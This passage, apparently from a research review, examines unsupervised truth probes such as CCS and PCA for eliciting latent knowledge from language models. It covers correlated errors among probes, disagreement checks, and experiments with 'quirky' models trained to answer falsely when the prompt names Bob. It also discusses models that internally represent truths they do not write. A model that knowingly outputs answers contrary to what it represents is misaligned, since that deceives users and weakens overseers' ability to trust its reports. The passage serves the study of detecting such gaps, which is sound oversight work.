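All k votes count in full if ρ is 0, but they count as only one vote if ρ is 1. In the misconception model, v is 0.145 × 0.855 = 0.124. The correlation ρ is the variance of θ divided by v, or 0.0385/0.124, which is about 0.31. Ten candidates therefore count as about 2.6 independent votes and twenty as about 2.9. Adding more candidates can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is about 3.2 here.

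Even this low figure overstates how much evidence a unanimous answer provides. If three independent candidates each erred on 14.5% of questions, 0.49% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. By the formula, the ten candidates in the model are equivalent to almost three independent ones, but 13.1% of their unanimous answers are wrong. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, which depends only on the correlation between pairs, whereas a unanimous error depends on how often all ten fail together.

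Sets of candidates with the same pairwise correlation can differ greatly in this respect. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, models a panel of separately trained language models and derives a formula for the probability that the whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer, which the paper calls the shared-error floor. Liu's model replaces the two kinds of question with a continuous range of difficulty, described by a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1).

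A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so candidates that get it wrong always agree with each other. For ten candidates with an error rate of 14.5% and a correlation of 0.31, Liu's formula gives a floor of 0.44%, while the misconception model gives 5%. About 0.8% of unanimous answers are wrong in Liu's model and 13.1% in the misconception model. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the risk of joint failure changes from input to input.

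You also can't calculate ρ from the answers alone, for the same reason as in the argument about two worlds. Suppose the 50 misconceptions among the 1,000 questions in the misconception model are instead very easy questions that every candidate gets right. The candidates give the same answers as before, and only the correct answers to those 50 questions have changed. But the correlation between errors drops from 0.31 to less than 0.01, and ten candidates now count as 9.5 votes instead of 2.6. With three candidates, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong falls from 6.9% to 0.13%.

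Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, faced this problem in combining answers from related AI agents. Many of the agents used the same underlying language model, so the method counted each group of similar agents as about one vote. On 160 exam questions, this raised accuracy to 71.6%, from 62.4% with a simple majority vote. In that pool, the largest group of related agents was also the least accurate.

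Across 2,852 smaller pools drawn from four benchmarks, discounting helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without labels. One version of the method tried to identify related agents by their shared errors. This failed when the related agents were in the majority, because the method then treated their answers as the truth and did not count their shared mistakes as errors.

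On three of the four benchmarks, using 20 labelled questions to pick the best single agent gave higher accuracy than any method Berti-Equille tested for combining answers. With candidate truth features, though, the labels may contain the shared misconception.

### When does disagreement measure error?

In some settings, disagreement is a surprisingly good guide to how often a system is wrong, and measuring it requires no labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers in the same way but with different random choices, then compared each pair's disagreement rate with the classifiers' error rates. Two classifiers with the same error rate could disagree at any rate from zero to twice that error rate. In one experiment, classifiers that differed only in their random starting point had an average error rate of 33.7%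 and disagreed on 30.7% of images. When they also learned from different images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

Jiang and colleagues proved that if a group of classifiers is calibrated, its members' disagreement rate and error rate are equal on average. For yes-or-no questions, take all the questions to which a fraction q of the group answers "yes". The group is calibrated if "yes" is correct for a fraction q of these questions, whatever the value of q. Two members picked at random disagree when one answers "yes" and the other "no", which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). A member picked at random is wrong if it answers "yes" when the truth is "no", or the reverse. If the group is calibrated, this happens with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). Since the two rates match at every q, they match overall.

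This is the favourable case for a disagreement check. When q is 1, everyone answers "yes", and calibration requires "yes" to be correct every time. A calibrated group is therefore never unanimously wrong. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular group is calibrated, and a set of candidates that share a misconception is not calibrated.

A match between the overall disagreement and error rates can't establish it either. In the misconception model, two candidates disagree on 17.1% of questions and each errs on 14.5%. If misconceptions made up 7.4% of questions instead of 5%, both rates would be 16.7%. Disagreement would appear to measure error perfectly, even though the system accepted the wrong answer on every misconception question. The rates would match because candidates disagree on 18% of ordinary questions but err on only 10%, which offsets the misconception questions, where they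 always err and never disagree. If misconceptions rose to 20% of questions, disagreement would fall to 14.4% while the error rate climbed to 28%.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that using the theorem in practice is circular. A researcher needs labels for new data to know whether a group is calibrated on it, and with those labels could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the published version of their paper, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resembles the training data.

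Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 image classifiers on one collection of small pictures and tested them on new pictures from that collection and on a second collection with the same ten categories. Calibration was worse on the second collection, and on both it worsened as they included images on which the classifiers disagreed more. The effect of disagreement is weak evidence about unanimous answers, which involve no disagreement. The worse calibration on the second collection is more relevant to truth features, because researchers would also be changing datasets, from questions people can answer to questions they can't.

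The harm from such a change seems to vary. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one type of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For classifiers already trained on a large image collection, error and disagreement stayed close in all but three combinations of training and test type. One exception was training on photographs and testing on sketches.

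Human labels may fail to reveal shared errors among candidate truth features. Suppose the labellers leave out every question they are unsure of, and the remaining questions happen to include no misconceptions. In the model, when three candidates all agree, their answer would be correct 99.9% of the time on the labelled questions, but only 93.1% of the time on the full range of questions users ask.

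## Do different search methods find different features?

A researcher can easily produce ten candidate probes by restarting CCS from new random weights or by switching to another method, prompt or layer. But all ten may detect the same feature, in which case their agreement is no stronger evidence than one probe's output.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raised this doubt with two proofs and a series of experiments. The proofs show that the CCS loss permits any yes-or-no feature. In some of the experiments, three different search methods found the same wrong feature.

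### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the best loss

For any yes-or-no property of the questions, let h(q) be 1 if question q has it and 0 if not. Suppose a probe assigns p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]², which is 0. The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q), which is also 0 because one of them is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers only indicate whether each question has the property.

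The property could be whether a question contains an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14, so the probe gives 1 to the copy ending in "Yes" and 0 to the copy ending in "No". For a question with an odd number of letters, it does the reverse. The loss is zero, although the probe's outputs have nothing to do with the meaning of the questions.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen pattern of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the proof replaces each of its two outputs for that pair, p, with 1 − p. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is 0.01 either way. The proof needs a small correction to the confidence term, because the original term rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues also used the corrected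 version in their experiments.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe could express them. Which probe training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no argument that these factors favour truth. Different search methods will produce different candidates only if they favour different features.

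### Three methods learn one person's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with two general-purpose methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. K-means sorts data into a chosen number of groups, in this case two. Both used the differences between the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair. They ran each method 50 times, with a different random seed each time, on T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the larger Chinchilla-70B, all of which are language models.

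In the first test, the probes were supposed to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means had learned to separate the prompts by the added word instead, and so had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

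The next test used a feature closer to human belief. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and then stated at random either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". All three methods learned Alice's opinion and did badly at classifying the reviews' actual sentiment. A probe trained with labels worked well, so the activations still contained the right answers. T5-11B gave similar results. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant and showed the effect clearly only when Alice repeated her view several times.

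If a researcher had taken one probe from each of the three methods, the probes would mostly have agreed with Alice, including on reviews she got wrong. In this particular case, a few reviews with trusted labels would have eliminated every probe that followed her, because her opinions were random and therefore wrong about half the time.

In a third test, a researcher could have missed the mistake even with some labels, because Alice's errors were confined to one of fourteen topics. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism and refused to give that answer. With Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies and did relatively well on everything else. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer. Half of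 the texts were about companies, so a researcher could have found the faulty CCS probes by checking them against a few randomly chosen labels, but a researcher whose trusted labels included no companies would have kept them.

Here, random seeds did produce different candidates. If each new seed has about a 50% chance of producing a CCS probe that follows Alice, all the probes will follow her about one time in eight with three seeds, and about one time in a thousand with ten. A disagreement check over ten seeds would almost certainly have flagged the company questions. In the test with Alice's stated opinions, new seeds would rarely have revealed any disagreement, because nearly all of Chinchilla's CCS probes followed her.

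The third result may not be general. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on three smaller models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* and could not reproduce the result. With Mistral-7B, no CCS probe followed Alice on companies, but the model's written answers did, and their accuracy on company questions fell from 96% to 39%. The researchers suspect that the smaller models did not represent her bias as prominently.

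It is also unclear whether any of these probes detect a belief. When the text states Alice's opinion, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the last word of the text repeats the word she used. Farquhar and colleagues mention this explanation and say it fits their results equally well. The experiments show that several methods can find the same wrong feature, but they are weaker evidence that models represent what Alice thinks.

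Changing the prompt may give more variety than changing the method. Laurito and colleagues tested PCA, which uses no labels, on a set of claims that included common misconceptions. It was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate when the prompt described a careful professor who avoids myths. Since the questions were the same, the two sets of answers must differ on at least 13% of them. A probe trained with labels scored 81% under both prompts, which suggests that the prompt changed what PCA found much more than it changed the information available to it.

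### Why CCS and PCA tend to agree

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two methods agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, they agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of questions, which is 82% when each is 90% accurate. In every case tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts.

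Excess agreement alone doesn't prove that two methods have found the same feature. Eckhardt and Lee's theorem shows that if some questions are harder than others, separate systems also agree more than independent ones would. But in this case there is a mathematical reason to expect the two methods to find the same feature.

Laurito and colleagues work it out as follows. Pick a direction, and let X be how far the "Yes" text of a pair lies along it and Y how far the "No" text does. After the usual centring, both have an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is:

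Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when X and Y are far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence term of CCS rewards. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which is roughly what the consistency term rewards. PCA picks the direction that maximizes the whole sum.

PCA has no rule about truth, and Farquhar and colleagues took its agreement with CCS as a sign that the consistency rule contributes little to what CCS finds. The algebra supports a slightly different explanation, that applying PCA to contrast pairs already builds in much of that rule. Either way, using a PCA probe alongside a CCS probe is unlikely to produce a new candidate. Schouten and Bloem found a similar overlap within their own method, which could search either for directions along which the two texts of a pair cancel out or for directions along which they move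 apart. When they compared the cancellation or separation with the ordinary variance of the activations, both searches had the same solution.

### Different directions can give the same answers

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Recent work has found that truth probes often point in quite different directions.

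*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different question sets to predict whether a model's own answer was right. The cosine similarity between probes was generally below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for two similar sets of trivia questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probe directions also change across layers and prompts. For simple facts, probes from early layers pointed in varying directions, while those from late layers pointed in similar ones. A probe trained on a plain statement was almost at right angles to one trained on the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?", but probes trained with different wordings of the question were closely aligned.

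More capable models may have fewer distinct truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction that works for affirmative statements and the one that works for both affirmative and negated statements became more alike as models improved.

Two probes at right angles can give identical answers, so a large angle between probes doesn't prove that they are different candidates. If two activations always have the same value, and one probe reads the first while another reads the second, the probes' directions have a cosine of 0 but the probes always give the same answer. Networks often store information redundantly, so this could happen on a larger scale.

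Two probes can also point in almost the same direction and give opposite answers. Suppose one activation is always 1 or −1 and a second is always 100 or −100. A probe with weights 1 and 0.1 and a probe with weights 1 and −0.1 have a cosine of 0.98. But the second activation contributes 10 to one probe's total and −10 to the other's, while the first contributes only 1 or −1 to each, so the probes give opposite answers to every question.

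The angle between two probes is also only loosely related to how they behave. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, the cosine between two probes accounted for about 35% of the variation in the accuracy lost when one replaced the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more extreme case. One probe was trained only on cases where the true answer was also the one prescribed to the model, and another was trained on a mixture of cases. The cosine between them was 0.55, an angle of about 57 degrees. In tests, the probe trained on the mixture ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly, while the other ranked them almost exactly backwards.

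A disagreement check depends on whether the probes give different answers to the questions a user will ask. According to Farquhar and colleagues, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* constructed several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. High accuracy on familiar questions limits how much probes can disagree there, since two probes that are each 95% accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions can disagree on at most 10% of them. It doesn't limit disagreement on unfamiliar questions, where the probes might differ widely or still share every misconception.

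### Does a model hold few belief-like features or many?

Burns expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently, so researchers could list them all. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model predicting internet text would benefit from tracking superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They also cite *My Reservations About Discovering Latent Knowledge*, which suggested in 2022 that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features.

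If Burns is right, a thorough search can find every candidate, including the model-belief feature if there is one. Any probes found after that repeat earlier ones. An exact copy never changes the result of a disagreement check, because it never disagrees with the original. Copies are harmful only if someone counts them as separate evidence.

If Farquhar and colleagues are right, the search might find twenty features that track human beliefs and stop before finding the one that tracks the model's own. Suppose there were 200 features for the beliefs of different groups and one for the model's. If the search were equally likely to find any of them, a set of twenty would include the model's about 10% of the time. A real search tends to find salient features first, so the chance would depend on how prominent the model's feature was.

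If the search found all 201 features, the system would instead send too many questions to people. Suppose each of the 200 group features independently disagreed with the common answer on 2% of questions. All 200 would then agree on 0.98^200, or about 2%, of questions, and the system would send the other 98% to people. Real groups tend to disagree about the same things, so their features would all agree more often than that, but a check that includes every fringe belief would still flag many questions. Training a probe to disagree, instead of listing features, wouldn't avoid this problem, because one of the many features could nearly always supply a different answer.

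The Alice experiments don't settle the dispute, because Alice appears in the prompt. Burns's claim was about features a model represents on every input, and he allowed that a prompt could make the model track a particular person's view. This exception may still matter a lot to users of the check, because ordinary documents and questions often mention what somebody thinks.

### What happened with more realistic distractions?

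Canavan and colleagues tested whether truth gets lost among features less artificial than bananas and sheds. They used the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One set of tests used GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. The researchers randomly picked one of the two solutions and attached an extra feature to it.

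| Added feature | How the researchers added it | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt says that a professor gave the same answer as one of the solutions | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

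Canavan and colleagues think the professor's answer reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient of the three. This explanation fits the other results, but they inferred salience from the drop in accuracy rather than measuring it separately. The professor's answer is also the closest of the three to a human-belief feature.

The methods included PCA, CCS, probes trained on an easier labelled task (comparing numbers), and bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt, and repeats the process. The methods differed considerably, but most lost accuracy for the same reason.

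Other tests used features that were already in the data. The LIAR dataset contains political statements, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. The same was true of nearly every method even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were the ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many components into one score.

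This success did not carry over to Civil Comments, a collection of comments from a news site, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity at least about as closely as it followed sexual explicitness. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, confirms that the PCA ensembles did not help there. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on this dataset, and PCA ensembles were the exception on the earlier one, so a researcher without labels would not have known which to trust. Including both in a disagreement check might have produced some useful flags, but Canavan and colleagues didn't test that.

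The mix of training examples also made a difference. One test used sequences of computer commands and measured each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one (guessing gives 0.5). When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which does not use those examples, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 0.67 with the smaller one. If a researcher trains every candidate on the same unbalanced examples, the candidates may all share the resulting weakness.

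Canavan and colleagues also ran a test on Llama 3.1 70B that included questions without an objective answer. They mixed solutions to maths problems with political value statements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and intermediate scores to the political claims.

They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variation in all the scores that came from variation within the maths scores:

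relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(equal mixture of maths and politics)

This figure is 50% if the two sets of scores look identical, and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster around the average maths score. Every label-free method and every method trained on easier labels scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. The methods were roughly as confident about political values as about arithmetic. Bootstrapped prompting labelled all politically liberal answers as correct.

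Treating probabilities near 0.5 as "no answer" would not have removed such claims, because their scores were not near 0.5. Several candidate features with the same political leaning would give such a claim similar, confident scores, and a check for disagreement would pass it as fact.

### How can consensus weighting strengthen a shared error?

Canavan and colleagues built their ensembles from either 128 or 256 probes, taken from random directions or from the leading PCA components. One way they set the weights was by consensus:

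1. Start with one probe.
2. Let the next probe label all the training examples.
3. If its labels match those of the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, add its scores. Otherwise, subtract them.
4. Repeat until every probe is in the ensemble.

Subtracting makes sense in principle. A label-free probe doesn't show which end of its scale means "true", so two probes that read the same feature could otherwise cancel out.

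Suppose nine probes track human belief and one tracks the truth, and human belief matches the truth on 95% of questions. The tenth probe agrees with the ensemble most of the time, so the rule adds it with the same weight as the others. If each probe gives +1 for "true" and −1 for "false", a false statement that people believe scores 9 − 1 = 8, and the ensemble accepts it. A disagreement check would have flagged the statement because the tenth probe disagreed with the others.

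If the ensemble follows a feature unrelated to truth, such as the professor's randomly assigned answers, a perfect truth probe agrees with the ensemble on about half of the examples, so the rule adds or subtracts the truth probe by chance. If the rule subtracts it, the only good probe in the ensemble counts toward the wrong answer on every example.

Shared errors can also get the highest scores. With ten candidates in the misconception model used earlier, an ordinary question gets nine right votes and one wrong vote on average, for a net score of 8, while a misconception gets all ten votes for the false answer, for a net score of 10. About 5% of all majority answers are wrong, but 13% of those with the maximum score are, so a user who trusts only the highest scores is more likely to be misled.

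For random probes, the rule also pulls the ensemble toward the most salient feature. Let u be the ensemble's current direction, v the next random direction, and C the covariance matrix of the contrast-pair differences. The rule adds v if it agrees with u on more than half of the examples, and subtracts it otherwise. If the differences are roughly bell-shaped, v and u agree on more than half of the examples when v·Cu is positive, so on average each step moves the ensemble in the direction Cu. Multiplying by C stretches a vector most along the directions where the data vary most, and repeating this is a standard way to compute the first PCA component. How close 256 probes get to that component depends on how strongly one feature dominates.

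The leading PCA components are different because PCA makes their scores uncorrelated on the training examples. Whether two of them agree slightly more or less than half of the time is therefore a poor guide to which sign each should have.

Canavan and colleagues also tried scaling the random probes so that their scores had equal variance, which should stop a few from dominating. This made performance worse on the problems with the professor's answer. Another scheme weighted each probe by its performance on the easy number comparisons, giving a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 about 55 times the weight of one at chance. Neither scheme reliably solved the problem. Labels can remove useless probes, but a human-belief feature would keep its weight because it gets easy questions right.

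### Can normalising by cluster remove the distraction?

Laurito and colleagues proposed removing salient distractions before the search begins. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activation lists in each contrast pair and groups pairs with similar averages into clusters. CCS already centres the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, but cluster normalisation centres and rescales each set within each cluster. Any label-free search can then run on the result.

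In the example with Alice, both texts of a pair contain her opinion, so it remains in their average. The pairs in which she says "positive" can therefore form one cluster, and the pairs in which she says "negative" can form another. Within the first cluster, every text ending in "positive" matches her opinion and every text ending in "negative" contradicts it. Centring each of these groups subtracts what its texts share, including whether they match Alice's opinion, and leaves the sentiment of the review for the probe to find.

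The method helped CCS considerably with Mistral-7B. These are average accuracies on the reviews:

| Distraction | Search method | Usual centring | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

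Canavan and colleagues found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA on the GSM8K problems with the professor's answer. Laurito and colleagues also found that it did not reduce sensitivity to prompts. With or without it, CCS was 76% accurate when the prompt included the careful professor and about 66% accurate with the plain prompt. They conclude that the method can't separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of someone the model is simulating.

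Their conclusion follows from how the clusters form, which is by the average activations of each pair. Suppose a human-belief feature adds 1 to the activations of the text people would call true and subtracts 1 from those of the other text in the pair. The two contributions cancel in the average, as they do for a truth feature. The clusters therefore don't depend on either feature, so normalising within them removes neither, and the search can still find both.

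## Do models hold a truth feature separate from human belief?

A better search can help only if the model contains a feature that departs from human belief. When all the candidates give the same wrong answer, there are three possible explanations:

- The model has no such feature. It represents what various people would say and nothing else, so no search would find a dissenting candidate.
- The model has one, but the search missed it. A different method, or some labels, might find it.
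- The search found the model-belief feature, but that feature is wrong too, because the model learned the misconception from its training text.

The disagreement check detects nothing in any of these cases, so researchers need other experiments to tell them apart. Since 2023 they have compared models' activations with the models' written answers, with popular misconceptions, and with beliefs that people have since abandoned. But the check depends on comparing activations with everything people believe today, and none of these experiments quite does that.

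### How simply does a model represent truth?

Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented only what a person would say, and he expected much stronger models to represent their own view as well. He thought this could fail if a model knew a great deal without connecting its knowledge to sentences, much as MuZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has concepts of the game with no link to language.

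Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, agreed with Burns that a good enough predictor would continue a series of correct answers, but thought the real question was how simple it would be to decode the truth from the model's activations. A search could find the rule "report what is true", or it could find "use all the information in the model to work out which answer would score best in training", which includes copying people's mistakes wherever the labels contain them. A search that prefers simple rules will find the first only if it is simpler. Christiano thought the first rule was more likely than not to be simpler, at least for some time after models pass human level. He argued that if a single direction in the activations marks truth, a linear probe that reads it is far simpler than any procedure for calculating answers that merely look true.

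That argument is weaker against a probe that only has to read a human-belief feature. The model could represent human belief and truth as single directions, in which case a preference for simplicity would not favor either one.

Christiano was also cautious about the CCS results. A model has to represent something close to the answer it is about to write, so he was not surprised that a search could be as accurate as asking the model directly. A more informative test is whether a probe stays right when the model's written answers are wrong.

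### Can a probe recover an answer the model doesn't give?

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for this test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They took eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and further trained a separate copy of each on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a wrong but fairly plausible rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 34 + 25 = 69 true and 34 + 25 = 59 false.

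The researchers then trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts for the easiest quarter of the questions, and tested them on Bob's prompts for the hardest quarter. This imitates supervising a strong model, where people can check easy cases but need answers on hard ones, and where the model's output may be false.

Probes on the middle layers tended to keep giving the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the answer the model was about to write. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. They could find this layer without looking at any of Bob's prompts.

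Each probe's score was the share of a gap in AUROC that it recovered. The lower end of the gap was set by a probe trained to give Bob's answers, which had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth on the hard questions. The upper end was set by a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts, which had 0.87. The best method, a labelled probe on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, or 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the name changed but the questions were no harder.

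Label-free methods did less well, particularly when the researchers trained them on all the questions together:

| Method | Gap recovered after training on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered after training on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 75% | Not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

In the right-hand column, the search clearly missed a feature that exists. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts did almost as well as one trained on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867), so the information was there. Training on every question, including those people cannot answer, made the results worse, even though this is supposed to be the advantage of a label-free search. Varied wording also hurt performance. With Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template and none of it when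 the templates varied. Ending each prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised recovery to 52%.

Probes trained on Bob's answers also still differed from the model's output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts. This suggests that the activations carried both sets of answers whichever name appeared in the prompt, which a disagreement check requires. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people or the model's output, provided it makes different mistakes.

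However, the training created this separation. It rewarded each model for giving the correct answer to Alice and a false one to Bob, so the model had to be able to compute both. Ordinary training text does not consistently link misconceptions to one name and corrections to another. The experiment shows that a probe can find the truth when a model represents it but outputs something false. It does not show whether an ordinary model represents the truth separately from a common misconception.

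The same study tested an anomaly detector that works without the correct answers. The researchers recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new pattern was by comparison. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But the method detects unusual processing, so it might miss a misconception that the model repeats in its usual way.

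### How much does a model know but not express?

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured a gap between what models know and what they write, and the gap appeared without special training. The paper considers all pairs of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer to a question, and defines a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to its output, while internal scores can use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks more pairs correctly than any external score does.

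One question in the study asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The question has two correct and four incorrect answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. When answers were scored by how likely the model (Gemma 2 9B) was to write them, the correct answer scored higher in only three pairs, and "BMW" scored far above the rest. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

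Over about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe showed more knowledge than any external score in all three models tested. The advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

So a model can know more than it writes. This gap is different from the one between what a model knows and what people believe. Gekhman and colleagues took the correct answers from Wikidata, a public database. Most people have no opinion on who released an obscure record, so a model can know such a fact without contradicting a popular belief. The probe also learned from labelled answers, mostly to questions the model could already answer correctly.

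### What do probes show on common misconceptions?

TruthfulQA comes closer to the problem because, according to *HalluLens* (2025), most of its 817 questions are about false beliefs that are common among people and therefore frequent in training text. *DePass* (2025) trained probes on TruthfulQA and on a set of simple factual claims, and the probes were often more than 90% accurate in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models.

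Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, made a more detailed comparison with eleven models of up to 14 billion parameters. They kept each question's answers entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Probes trained with labels had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. These are the results for the four models on which they also ran CCS:

| Model | Asking the model whether the answer is true | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
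|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

On ordinary questions, asking Qwen2-7B directly worked about as well as reading its activations. The two methods differed greatly only on misconceptions, where the model confidently endorses the wrong answer. The feature the labelled probe found also affects what the model writes. When Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along it, the error rate on TruthfulQA went from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while pushing along a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point.

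These results make it less likely that models represent only the popular answer. They also show that a search can miss much of what a labelled probe finds. CCS achieved only about 13% of the labelled probe's advantage over guessing with GPT-2, but 83% with Mistral-7B.

However, a probe could score highly on TruthfulQA without tracking truth. The wrong answers are mostly things that people believe, so the probe could read the human-belief feature and reverse it. CCS is especially vulnerable to this. If it found the human-belief feature, a researcher who used TruthfulQA's labels to decide which end of the CCS scale means "true" would pick the reversed end.

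A reversed human-belief feature should do much worse than guessing on ordinary questions, where people are usually right. Cho and colleagues tested probes trained only on TruthfulQA on three sets of ordinary questions, and the average AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, mostly close to 0.5. These scores are too high for a simply reversed feature and too low for a general truth feature, so the probes may have learned some mixture. Training on three datasets at once and testing on another gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91 for the five larger models but hardly helped GPT-2. The larger models therefore seem to have a feature that works across several kinds of question. For a disagreement check, the most useful test is to train probes on ordinary facts and test them on misconceptions, because people can supply trusted labels only for the ordinary facts.

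Even a perfect score on TruthfulQA would not rule out a modified form of Burns's guess. Writing the benchmark required knowing the right answers, and the models have read text by people who know them. A feature that tracks what well-informed people believe would therefore score as well as one that tracks the model's own view. In the 1840 example, this would be the scholars' feature, which catches the error about whales but not the one about cholera.

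### Does a model separate truth from what people once believed?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote two kinds of false statement on the same topics for each of fifteen characters, including Charles Darwin. One kind was accepted in the character's time, such as the claim that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". The other would have seemed false even then. If a truth probe were tracking what the character would say, its scores should separate the two kinds once the model plays the character.

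They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice and scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The model took on the characters almost perfectly, but the probe's score for falsehoods the characters believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. When challenged, the model defended these falsehoods 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would also have accepted.

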